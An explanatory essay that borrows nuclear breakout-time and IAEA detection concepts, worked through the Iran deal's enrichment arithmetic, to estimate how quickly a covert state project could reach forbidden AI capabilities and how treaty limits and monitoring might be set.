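# Nuclear latency and breakout time as concepts for AI capability thresholds

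## What nuclear latency and breakout time mean, and how breakout time is calculated

A state has nuclear latency when it has the materials, plants and skills to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Breakout time is how long a state would take, after deciding to cross an agreed line, to gain the forbidden capability, which in practice usually means enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Since 2025 writers on AI have borrowed both ideas, because an agreement to limit AI would raise the same questions about how fast a party could reach a forbidden capability by cheating or leaving, and whether the others would have time to act.

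A state can have nuclear latency whether or not it intends to build a weapon. Japan is the standard example. It enriches uranium, has separated tonnes of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and has the industry needed to build a bomb, but it accepts international inspection and has never built one. A threshold state has such advanced latency that it could build a weapon within weeks or months.

Hedging is a policy of deliberately keeping or building latency so that the option of a weapon stays open. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite used the idea to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. Many governments had abandoned their weapons programs, chosen not to start them, or hedged, which Levite attributed mainly to the political climate the United States had created. Outside observers can find it hard to tell a hedging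 state from one that simply wants reactor fuel, because both may own the same machines.

A state can build a weapon using its declared plants, which inspectors already visit, or secret ones. Using secret plants is called sneak-out, and the standard calculation of breakout time does not cover it.

### Warning time in the first plan for control

The idea that arms control should buy time dates back to the first American plan for controlling the bomb, which a State Department board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal delivered to Dean Acheson's committee in March 1946. The plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed that an international authority own every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The board rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because reactors that produce power also produce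 plutonium, and it saw no way for inspectors to rule out diversion of that plutonium. The authority would spread its plants over many countries so that no government would gain much by seizing those on its own soil.

A government might still seize them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that it would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, which would give other countries time to prepare. The report estimated that a government would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from fuel diverted from a licensed power reactor, because the authority would have "denatured" the fuel by mixing in material that made it unsuitable for bombs. Acheson's committee also estimated that disclosing the facts other nations needed to judge the plan might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise arm itself in five.

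The board's endpoint was an arsenal large enough to matter in war, whereas today's is enough material for a single bomb, which a state reaches much earlier. The board was also confident that nobody could hide a weapons programme, because getting from mine to bomb required so many large and unusual undertakings. That confidence depended on a rule the world never adopted, which would have made any national uranium mine or enrichment plant illegal whatever its purpose. It also depended on the enrichment technology of the time. The plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used vast amounts of power, but the board warned that enrichment might not always require this. States now enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which need far less space and power.

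### How much material, and how soon inspectors must notice

Because governments kept their own plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, took on the job of monitoring them. Its inspectors need to know how much missing material is too much. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of that isotope, and 8 kg for plutonium. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the minimum needed for an explosion, and an experienced weapons state can manage with less.

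Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must notice. The IAEA answers with conversion times, the time needed to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same, as pure compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
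| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months |

These estimates are cautious because they assume that the state has already built the conversion plants, tested the process with dummy parts, and made and tested all the weapon's non-nuclear parts. An earlier edition of the glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, therefore said that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The IAEA uses "detection time" to mean the time available for noticing a step towards a weapon, and it plans the frequency of its inspections accordingly. The term can also mean the time that actually passes between the start of a violation and its discovery by the other parties. Detection is timely when the actual time is shorter than the available time by enough to allow a response.

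### The separative-work calculation

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium containing less than 5%, and weapons use uranium containing about 90%. Calculating how long it takes to enrich uranium to weapons grade requires a measure of effort that does not depend on the starting concentration.

In 1941, the physicist Paul Dirac devised a way to measure a centrifuge's work. He assigned the gas a "value" at each concentration and measured the machine by the value it adds. The gain in concentration is not an adequate measure because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out, a centrifuge full of a pure isotope spins as usual but enriches nothing.

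A plant splits its feed into a product richer in uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, that is poorer. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and w the fractions of uranium-235 in them. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W and fF = pP + wW. The separative work is

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

S is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit (SWU). In MIT's account, S is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal chain of machines, and therefore to the energy and capital that enrichment requires.

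Now take 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, which holds the 25 kg of uranium-235 in one significant quantity. Suppose that the plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the tails. The two balance equations give 6,067 kg of feed and about 6,040 kg of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so

S = 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,040 × 5.771 − 6,067 × 4.869, or about 5,360 SWU.

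If the plant starts instead with uranium at 60% and leaves 20% in the tails, it needs only 48.7 kg of feed, and the same formula gives 62 SWU. Making that feed from natural uranium took about 6,100 SWU, so 99% of the total enrichment work was already done.

Enrichment removes the other isotope, uranium-238, and the early stages remove nearly all of it. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235. Reaching 60% therefore takes much more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. The table applies the formula to the same 27.8 kg from different starting points.

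| Starting material | Left in tails | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,070 kg | 5,360 SWU | none |
| 3.67% | 0.3% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 127 kg | 510 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 99% |

The last two rows differ only in how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its discarded uranium, called tails. Leaving more wastes material but reduces the enrichment work needed, so a government with spare material and little time will accept the waste.

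Breakout time is the enrichment work remaining divided by the work the state's centrifuges can do in a year. A negotiator can therefore lengthen it by limiting the centrifuges or the stock of partly enriched uranium.

### How the 2015 Iran deal reached one year

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, limited both. While the negotiations were still going on, the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. The promised year is not a term of the agreement. As the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2022) notes, the deal does not explicitly mandate any such timeline. The text annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution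 2231* sets quantities that inspectors can count:

- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the first-generation IR-1 type, for 10 years
- no enrichment above 3.67%, for 15 years
- no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, at up to 3.67%, for 15 years

The official estimate of one year follows from these figures. At about 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s do 4,554 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium alone, they would need 5,360 / 4,554 years, or 14 months. The permitted stock shortens this. Its 300 kg of gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium, from which Iran could extract 7.6 kg at 90% for about 530 SWU. The other 20.2 kg would have to come from natural uranium, for about 3,890 SWU. The total is 4,420 SWU, which takes 11.6 months of continuous running. Rearranging the machines to produce 90% instead of 3.67% adds a few weeks, which brings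 the total to the official year.

Both limits were necessary. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. With that stock, it could have discarded tails as rich as natural uranium and made its 27.8 kg using about 1,460 SWU. The 5,060 machines would have done this in under four months, so cutting the number of machines without reducing the stock would have achieved little. The same calculation helps explain the pre-deal estimate. Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), and 10,000 of them would have needed just under two months, again excluding time for rearrangement.

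The one-year estimate depends on how much enrichment work an IR-1 does. At 0.8 SWU a year per machine, breakout takes 13 months, and at 1.0 it takes ten and a half. This uncertainty is fairly small, because inspectors had reported on the IR-1 for more than a decade and the United States reportedly ran a set of the machines to test its own assumptions. Newer models have no such public record. Analysts also disagree about how many machines would break during a breakout, how much material Iran would waste and how fast it could install more centrifuges. The deal let Iran keep another 1,044 IR-1s at its Fordow site on condition that they enriched no uranium. If those ran too, the calculated breakout time would be less than ten months.

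The choice of one year was as much political as technical. Jon Wolfsthal, who had served on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the aim was to leave enough time for an international response. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time had been useful for structuring the technical bargaining and for "selling it politically".

### What the number leaves out

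Besides producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, Iran would have had to turn the gas into metal, cast and machine the core, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the negotiations ended, US intelligence estimated that these steps would also take a year. It assumed, however, that Iran could take them while the centrifuges were running, so the total for a complete weapon would still be about one year. Others thought building the bomb would take longer than producing the material. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, cited by the Arms Control Association, allowed six months for the material and two years for the bomb. A warhead small enough for a missile takes further work, and a state that wants a usable deterrent would probably want several weapons and perhaps a test. The deal also restricted work on the weapon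 itself, though the breakout figure does not reflect these restrictions. It barred Iran from working with uranium metal for 15 years, from simulating nuclear explosions on computers, and from developing suitable detonation systems without approval.

Secret plants are a more serious omission. The one-year estimate assumes that Iran would make its material in declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly catch it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* observes. For that reason, the US government long considered secret plants the likelier route. The negotiators knew this, and a US official listed a covert path to the bomb alongside those through Iran's known sites in a statement published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The deal addressed the covert path through access and surveillance. Inspectors could monitor Iran's uranium ore for 25 years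 and its production of centrifuge rotors for 20, which would have made a secret plant hard to supply. They could also ask to see a suspected undeclared site. Under the UN Security Council text, Iran and the inspectors then had 14 days to settle the matter, the other parties had up to seven to advise, and Iran had three to comply, for a total of up to 24 days from the request. That limit doesn't cover the time a site might operate before anyone had grounds to ask, which is the period that matters for sneak-out.

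Breakout time also assumes that a state has decided to build a weapon, and it can't be used to predict that decision. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran's breakout time shrank to about a week, while US intelligence continued to judge that Iran was not building a weapon. The Arms Control Association concludes that breakout time measures capacity and not intent, and that treating it as a countdown can make a military strike look necessary when there is still time for diplomacy. A longer breakout time can still be desirable, since other governments may misjudge a state's intentions and a year gives them more time to discover them. But the deal's limits apply only to material and machines. In 2016, just after the deal took effect, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran faced no insurmountable technical barrier to a weapon.

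## Estimating how quickly a party could reach a forbidden AI capability

An estimate of AI breakout time has the same form as the enrichment calculation: the work remaining divided by the rate at which a party can do it. AI chips take the place of centrifuges, and the arithmetic operations they perform, counted in FLOP, take the place of separative work. For a single training run,

time = training FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

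Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the figures here are based on 40%. Analysts count chips of different models in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Each H100 has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

Suppose a party has hidden 500,000 H100-equivalents. Together they perform 500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. The table gives the time for other runs and other numbers of chips.

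| H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 4 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 29 days | 19 months |
| 3 million | 23 hours | 5 days | 96 days |

These times are much shorter than some published estimates of AI breakout. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project dated July 2026, recommends an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. The scenario estimates that a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The formula gives 29 days for the same chips to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures differ so much because they are times to different capabilities.

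### The forbidden capability and the starting point

The simplest rule for an agreement is to forbid training runs above a certain size. That puts an exact number in the formula and gives inspectors something to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes such caps. But the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and training compute is an unreliable guide to how close a model is to that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A ban on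 runs above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have allowed some of the most capable models of 2026.

An agreement could instead forbid a level of performance, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help. This comes closer to what the parties fear, but nobody knows how much compute a new level of performance requires until a developer has reached it. An analyst therefore has to forecast that amount, which is the numerator of the formula, and forecasts can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

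Breakout time also depends on which model the party starts with. A government may already have the best model that the agreement permits, may have stolen a better one, or may have to begin with open weights, the published parameters of a model that anyone can download and train further. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. An analyst could add those nine months to China's breakout time, but a successful theft of weights would remove most of that delay immediately.

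The gap would probably close under an agreement. If a treaty stops the leader at a fixed level and lets the others develop up to it, all parties will eventually start from that level. The nine months would then matter only in the early years of the treaty.

### Counting the chips

Chips are the part of the estimate that most resembles nuclear accounting, because a few companies design them, a few factories make them, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, corrected an error in its count of the world's AI chips of about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5% of the total. That implies a world stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The stock is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

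Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a government can obtain without permission. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and somewhat larger than the hidden project in Plan A. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s. Newer chips would deliver more computing power for the same electricity.

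These figures do not show that China could hide as many chips from treaty inspectors. Smugglers had to get past American export controls, whereas a treaty would add inspections inside China. But the upper end of Epoch's interval is more than five times the lower end, so even outsiders who know that smuggling is happening cannot measure it closely. An inspector starting from such records would not know whether a missing stock of chips could finish a given run in ten days or fifty.

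An analyst also has to decide whether to count rented chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A government that openly left an agreement could lose access to rented chips within hours, so they belong in an estimate of what it could do secretly, but not of what it could do after leaving.

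Even an accurate count in H100-equivalents compares chips only by operations per second, while a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out. The resulting uncertainty resembles the dispute over how much separative work an Iranian centrifuge could do, but it is probably larger, because China increasingly uses its own chips. A training run also needs fast connections between its chips, so a government that scatters them over many small sites to avoid discovery will get lower utilisation.

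### Why a hidden project might need a decade

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can audit. AI Futures Project expects that without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. A hidden project would therefore start only about a year's work away from superintelligence, and one reader of the scenario asked why the project should need more than ten years to do that work.

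The paper responds that compute is a key driver of progress and that a hidden project would have very little of it. It assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the stock of early 2026, and that about half will be used for AI research and development. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have 1/200 of that research compute. The paper estimates that a hidden project would have about 1/30 of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

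Research needs so much compute because the final training run comes at the end of a long search. Researchers test ideas on smaller models, discard most of them, and combine the successful ones in larger trials. Any AI models that do part of the research also need chips to run on. A thief with the complete recipe for a model could skip this search and retrain the model in days, but no recipe for superintelligence exists yet. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability at Anthropic, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

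The published figures for the size of the hidden project differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, states that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. 1.5% of 200 million chips is 3 million, six times the 500,000 in the scenario.

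The plan's supplement on covert projects offers a likely explanation. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million chips in the world, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million chips. The 1.5% thus seems to be a rounded upper limit, whereas one branch of the plan's story assumes 500,000 chips, or 0.25%. The supplement's median estimate was higher, at about 1.5 million chips before allowing for the chance of detection.

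In the branch with 500,000 chips, the project appears to be on course for superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the controls take full effect. The team puts the chance that a hidden project would surpass top human experts before 2040 without being caught at around 10%, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50%. These estimates are tentative. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained.

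### Staff, better methods and help from AI

A hidden project also needs researchers, and other governments may notice when well-known researchers stop publishing or change jobs. The project could make up for a small staff by learning from research done elsewhere. Plan A would make this easy, since it requires all AI research to be public. Plan A accepts that new methods will reach hidden projects and therefore calls for permitted progress to come mainly from adding chips, which hidden projects cannot copy.

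Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency had been rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, a limit on chips quickly becomes less effective. A party with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need four years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it waited a year before starting, it could reach the same capability with eight months of training. After two years it would need 40 days, and after three years about a week.

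Efficiency would probably rise more slowly under an agreement, because researchers make many of these improvements by experimenting on large numbers of chips. Plan A considers a scenario in which a stricter agreement dismantles the chip industry but a hidden project keeps 100,000 chips. The project improves efficiency by a factor of between 10 and 100 over the 2030s, which is only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. Even so, Plan A estimates that by 2040 the project might be a few years from fully automating AI research. Assuming sixfold rather than 1.3-fold annual growth changes a ten-year estimate far more than any plausible error in counting chips.

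AI systems now do some of the research themselves. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI help with research. Doubling the pace of research would halve the time needed for a fixed amount of remaining work. It is less clear how much AI help would speed up a hidden project, because Anthropic has far more chips than such a project would for running its models and testing their ideas, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under Plan A, a hidden project would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because the parties would monitor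 what users do with them.

### Giving a range

Because many inputs are uncertain, an analyst should give a range and state the assumptions behind each end. A simple way is to estimate how long the leading laboratory would have needed to finish the work, then adjust for the hidden project's smaller stock of chips. The table shows the results if the pace of research is proportional to compute, and if it is proportional to the square root of compute, so that a project with a quarter of the chips works at half the speed.

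| Work left at the leader's pace | Leader's advantage in compute | Time if pace is proportional to compute | Time if pace follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 times | 30 years | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | 5 times | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 months | 30 times | 7.5 years | 16 months |
| 3 months | 5 times | 15 months | 7 months |

The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed, but its estimate of 14 years falls between the two figures in the first row. In the second row, the project hides six times as many chips, or 3 million, and the decade looks much less secure. The lower rows show what would be lost by waiting to negotiate. One of the plan's authors likewise writes that covert projects would be far more worrying if the deal began when AI was already automating much of its own development.

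An agreement meant to guarantee warning should rely on the shorter times, just as the IAEA relies on cautious conversion times. The times in the table don't account for published discoveries that the project could copy, which would make the times even shorter.

### Where AI differs from uranium

Uranium enriched to 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed for weapons grade. Enrichment is therefore far from linear when measured by concentration, although writers who compare it with AI sometimes call enrichment linear and AI progress exponential. An AI developer may likewise be nearer to a dangerous capability than it appears from its current models.

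Unlike uranium enrichment, AI development can speed itself up, because a better model can help to develop the next one. A centrifuge plant of a given size does the same amount of separative work each month, however much uranium it has already enriched. Suppose that an AI project has twelve months of work left at its present pace, and that the pace doubles each time it finishes a quarter of that work. The four quarters would take 3 months, 6.5 weeks, 3 weeks and 11 days, so the project would finish in less than six months. An inspector who discovered it halfway through the work would have about five weeks left, instead of the six months that a steady pace would have allowed. A shortage of chips might weaken this feedback, because AI researchers cannot test ideas faster than the available hardware allows. Different assumptions about how much it would do so are one of the main reasons that some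 estimates are longer than others.

Model weights also differ from enriched uranium because they can be copied. A state that ships its uranium abroad must enrich more to replace it, but a government that deletes a model may have kept a copy, and a thief can take a copy while the owner still has the model. Plan A tries to limit copying by giving its data centres outside connections so slow that transferring a model would take decades, and by searching people for storage devices as they leave. These precautions cannot recover copies made before the agreement.

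The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as a significant quantity. That figure is based on the physics of a nuclear explosion, which does not change as technology improves. AI has no comparable fixed quantity. A threshold in FLOP reflects what developers can do with current methods, so the parties would have to lower it as those methods become more efficient.

Some critics of Plan A think this problem could invalidate the whole estimate. They expect researchers to discover a far more efficient learning method, after which superintelligence might need only modest hardware. One critic notes that, by a common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of one H100. Estimates for the brain vary by orders of magnitude, but if this one is right, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would already have enough hardware for half a million human-level minds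 and would need only the learning method.

The paper replies that sudden discoveries of this size, which work with far less compute than leading developers use, have been rare. It cites the long and unsuccessful study of brain-like designs as evidence that the problem is hard. It also expects public research to weaken the incentive to race for new methods, since no company could keep one to itself. This makes an early discovery less likely, but it does not lengthen the breakout time if one occurs. The paper concedes that a new method would be immediately available to any hidden project and that nobody could take it back. Astral Codex Ten accepts a similar limit even without a sudden breakthrough. It says that once ordinary progress allows someone to train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's computers, a few scattered machines would be enough to cheat, and governments that distrust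 each other could no longer rely on inspections.

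## Setting limits and monitoring so that a violation is caught in time

An agreement to limit AI gives useful warning only if the parties can discover a violation and stop it before the violator reaches the forbidden capability. Breakout time must therefore be longer than detection time and response time combined, with a margin for error. Suppose inspectors need six months to notice a secret project, and governments need three more to decide on a response and carry it out. The true breakout time must then exceed nine months. If the analysts' estimate might be three times too long, the parties should aim for an estimated breakout time of more than 27 months.

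Average detection times can mislead. If inspectors have the same chance each month of discovering a secret project and take six months on average to find one, 37% of projects will still be undetected after six months and 5% after 18 months. Parties that want to catch 19 out of 20 violators should plan for a detection time of 18 months. This raises the target from 27 months to more than five years if the response time and margin stay the same.

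### The test for strategic arms treaties

The United States applied a similar test to its treaties with the Soviet Union. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency conceded to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1978 that some cheating on SALT II, a proposed limit on long-range missiles and bombers, might go undetected. But the agency maintained that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance.

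A year later the United States lost two listening posts in Iran. According to The New York Times, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify the treaty adequately. He considered the gap tolerable because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete anything that might violate the treaty.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that the United States had failed to deter them. Its main examples included the SS-25 missile, which American intelligence had evidently seen, so the failure was in the response. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, also judged that the response to violations was probably the weakest part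 of verification, and cited North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

Later versions of the test explicitly included the response to a violation. A 1989 US assessment of the START treaty, cited in Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposed three questions for deciding whether a treaty is verifiable, including whether remedies could reverse the damage soon enough.

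The Cold War standard tolerated small violations because a few hidden missiles would have added little to an arsenal of thousands. An agreement to prevent superintelligence can tolerate fewer of them, since one successful project could defeat its purpose.

### Choosing the permitted capability by the time left

In September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one advocate of a pause in AI development proposed using breakout time to set the limit, as negotiators had done in the 2015 Iran deal. The pause would permit a model only if a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. These include fully automated AI research, in which each model builds its successor, and the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. A model that was harmless in itself could exceed the limit if it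 would help its owner build a dangerous one too quickly.

The advocate chose two to three years so that the true figure would be at least one year. Governments would still have time to act if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, but they might not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months. The one-year minimum is a guess at how fast institutions move, based partly on the fact that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

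The parties could reach the target breakout time by restricting either models or chips. A pause that permitted OpenAI's GPT-6 might have about the same breakout time as one that permitted twice as many chips but no model better than Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0. The limit would also change over time. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause could order the parties to delete the best permitted models and return to the previous generation. If someone published the weights of a model above the limit, the authority would reduce the number of chips that each party could hold.

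The approach follows the design rule, but its numbers are all judgements, not measurements. The advocate thought fully automated AI research was only one to two years away at the current pace, which is short of the target. On "gut instinct", the advocate favoured destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest models. That would gain only a little time, because anyone could start again from the best open-weight models, which the advocate estimated were six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding this delay to the original one to two years gives 18 to 32 months, so the pause would be certain to meet its target only if it also reduced the number of chips.

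A threefold margin may also be too small. The previous section's estimates for a project with one-thirtieth of the leader's compute ranged from 5.5 to 30 years, depending only on how strongly the pace of research responds to compute.

### Caps on training and on undeclared chips

If a limit has to change over time, someone needs the authority to change it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, lets the head of a technical body lower the limits immediately if delay would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it.

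The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Developers who plan a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the run uses only methods on an approved list. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly than limit FLOP, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

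MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the main cap is set low because of this uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

To enforce the caps, the draft requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take them about four years, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs when MIRI published the draft, would take about 2,000 years. MIRI gives two years for the smaller run because it assumes a less precise number format, in which an H100 runs twice as fast.

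One critic thought the limit of 16 H100s was too strict because models trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP had not caused a catastrophe. The critic calculated that a site with 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match those models, even with methods ten times as efficient. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as in the previous section, that tenfold gain would take only about 15 months.

Three years of sixfold yearly gains reduce the compute needed by a factor of 216. If a site with 16 H100s would now need 2,000 years to match a given model, it would need about nine years after three years of such gains and three months after five. MIRI assumes threefold yearly gains, which would leave 73 years after three years and eight after five. Sixteen chips also have too little memory to train a frontier model of today's size, so the site would need methods that work with smaller models.

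The draft restricts research because inspectors would otherwise have to look for ever smaller sites as methods improved. Even at threefold gains a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would enforce the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which MIRI considers practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Plan A, by contrast, requires researchers to publish their work, so it would have to tighten its limits on hidden compute as methods improved.

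The caps do little to slow a government that openly seizes a declared data centre. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. MIRI acknowledges the concern that breakout time may be too short while the chips exist. It says a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and concentrates them in known places partly so that other parties can disable them if necessary.

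### What monitoring contributes to detection time

Inspectors can compare the number of chips that factories have made with the number that governments have declared. A shortfall in the declarations suggests how many chips are missing, but not where they are or what they are being used for. Under MIRI's draft, governments would declare their chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A discrepancy that inspectors could find only through the register might therefore go unnoticed for up to three months.

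Inspectors inside a data centre can notice a violation much sooner, because they can check whether its chips are running existing models or training new ones. But they can inspect only the sites they know about. To find the others, governments rely on intelligence, including satellite images, records of electricity use and whistleblowers. Intelligence can take years to produce a result and may depend on luck. Ifft recalls that a dissident group exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that an accidental anthrax leak that killed people nearby exposed illegal Soviet production.

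The available estimates for AI mostly concern how large a site must be before someone can find it. The table lists MIRI's judgements alongside the time each site would need to complete a run at 50% utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Same capability after three years of sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 8 months | 317 years | 18 months |
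| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 32 years | 54 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 2 days | 3 years | 5 days |
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours | 4 months | 13 hours |

MIRI expects governments to locate the large data centres within days or weeks. It gives no comparable estimate for a site with 1,000 H100s, which could exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP before the register is next updated. The agreement could survive that violation, because the cap is meant to be far below the danger level. After three years of rapid progress in methods, however, the same site could match the largest training runs of 2025 in less than two months.

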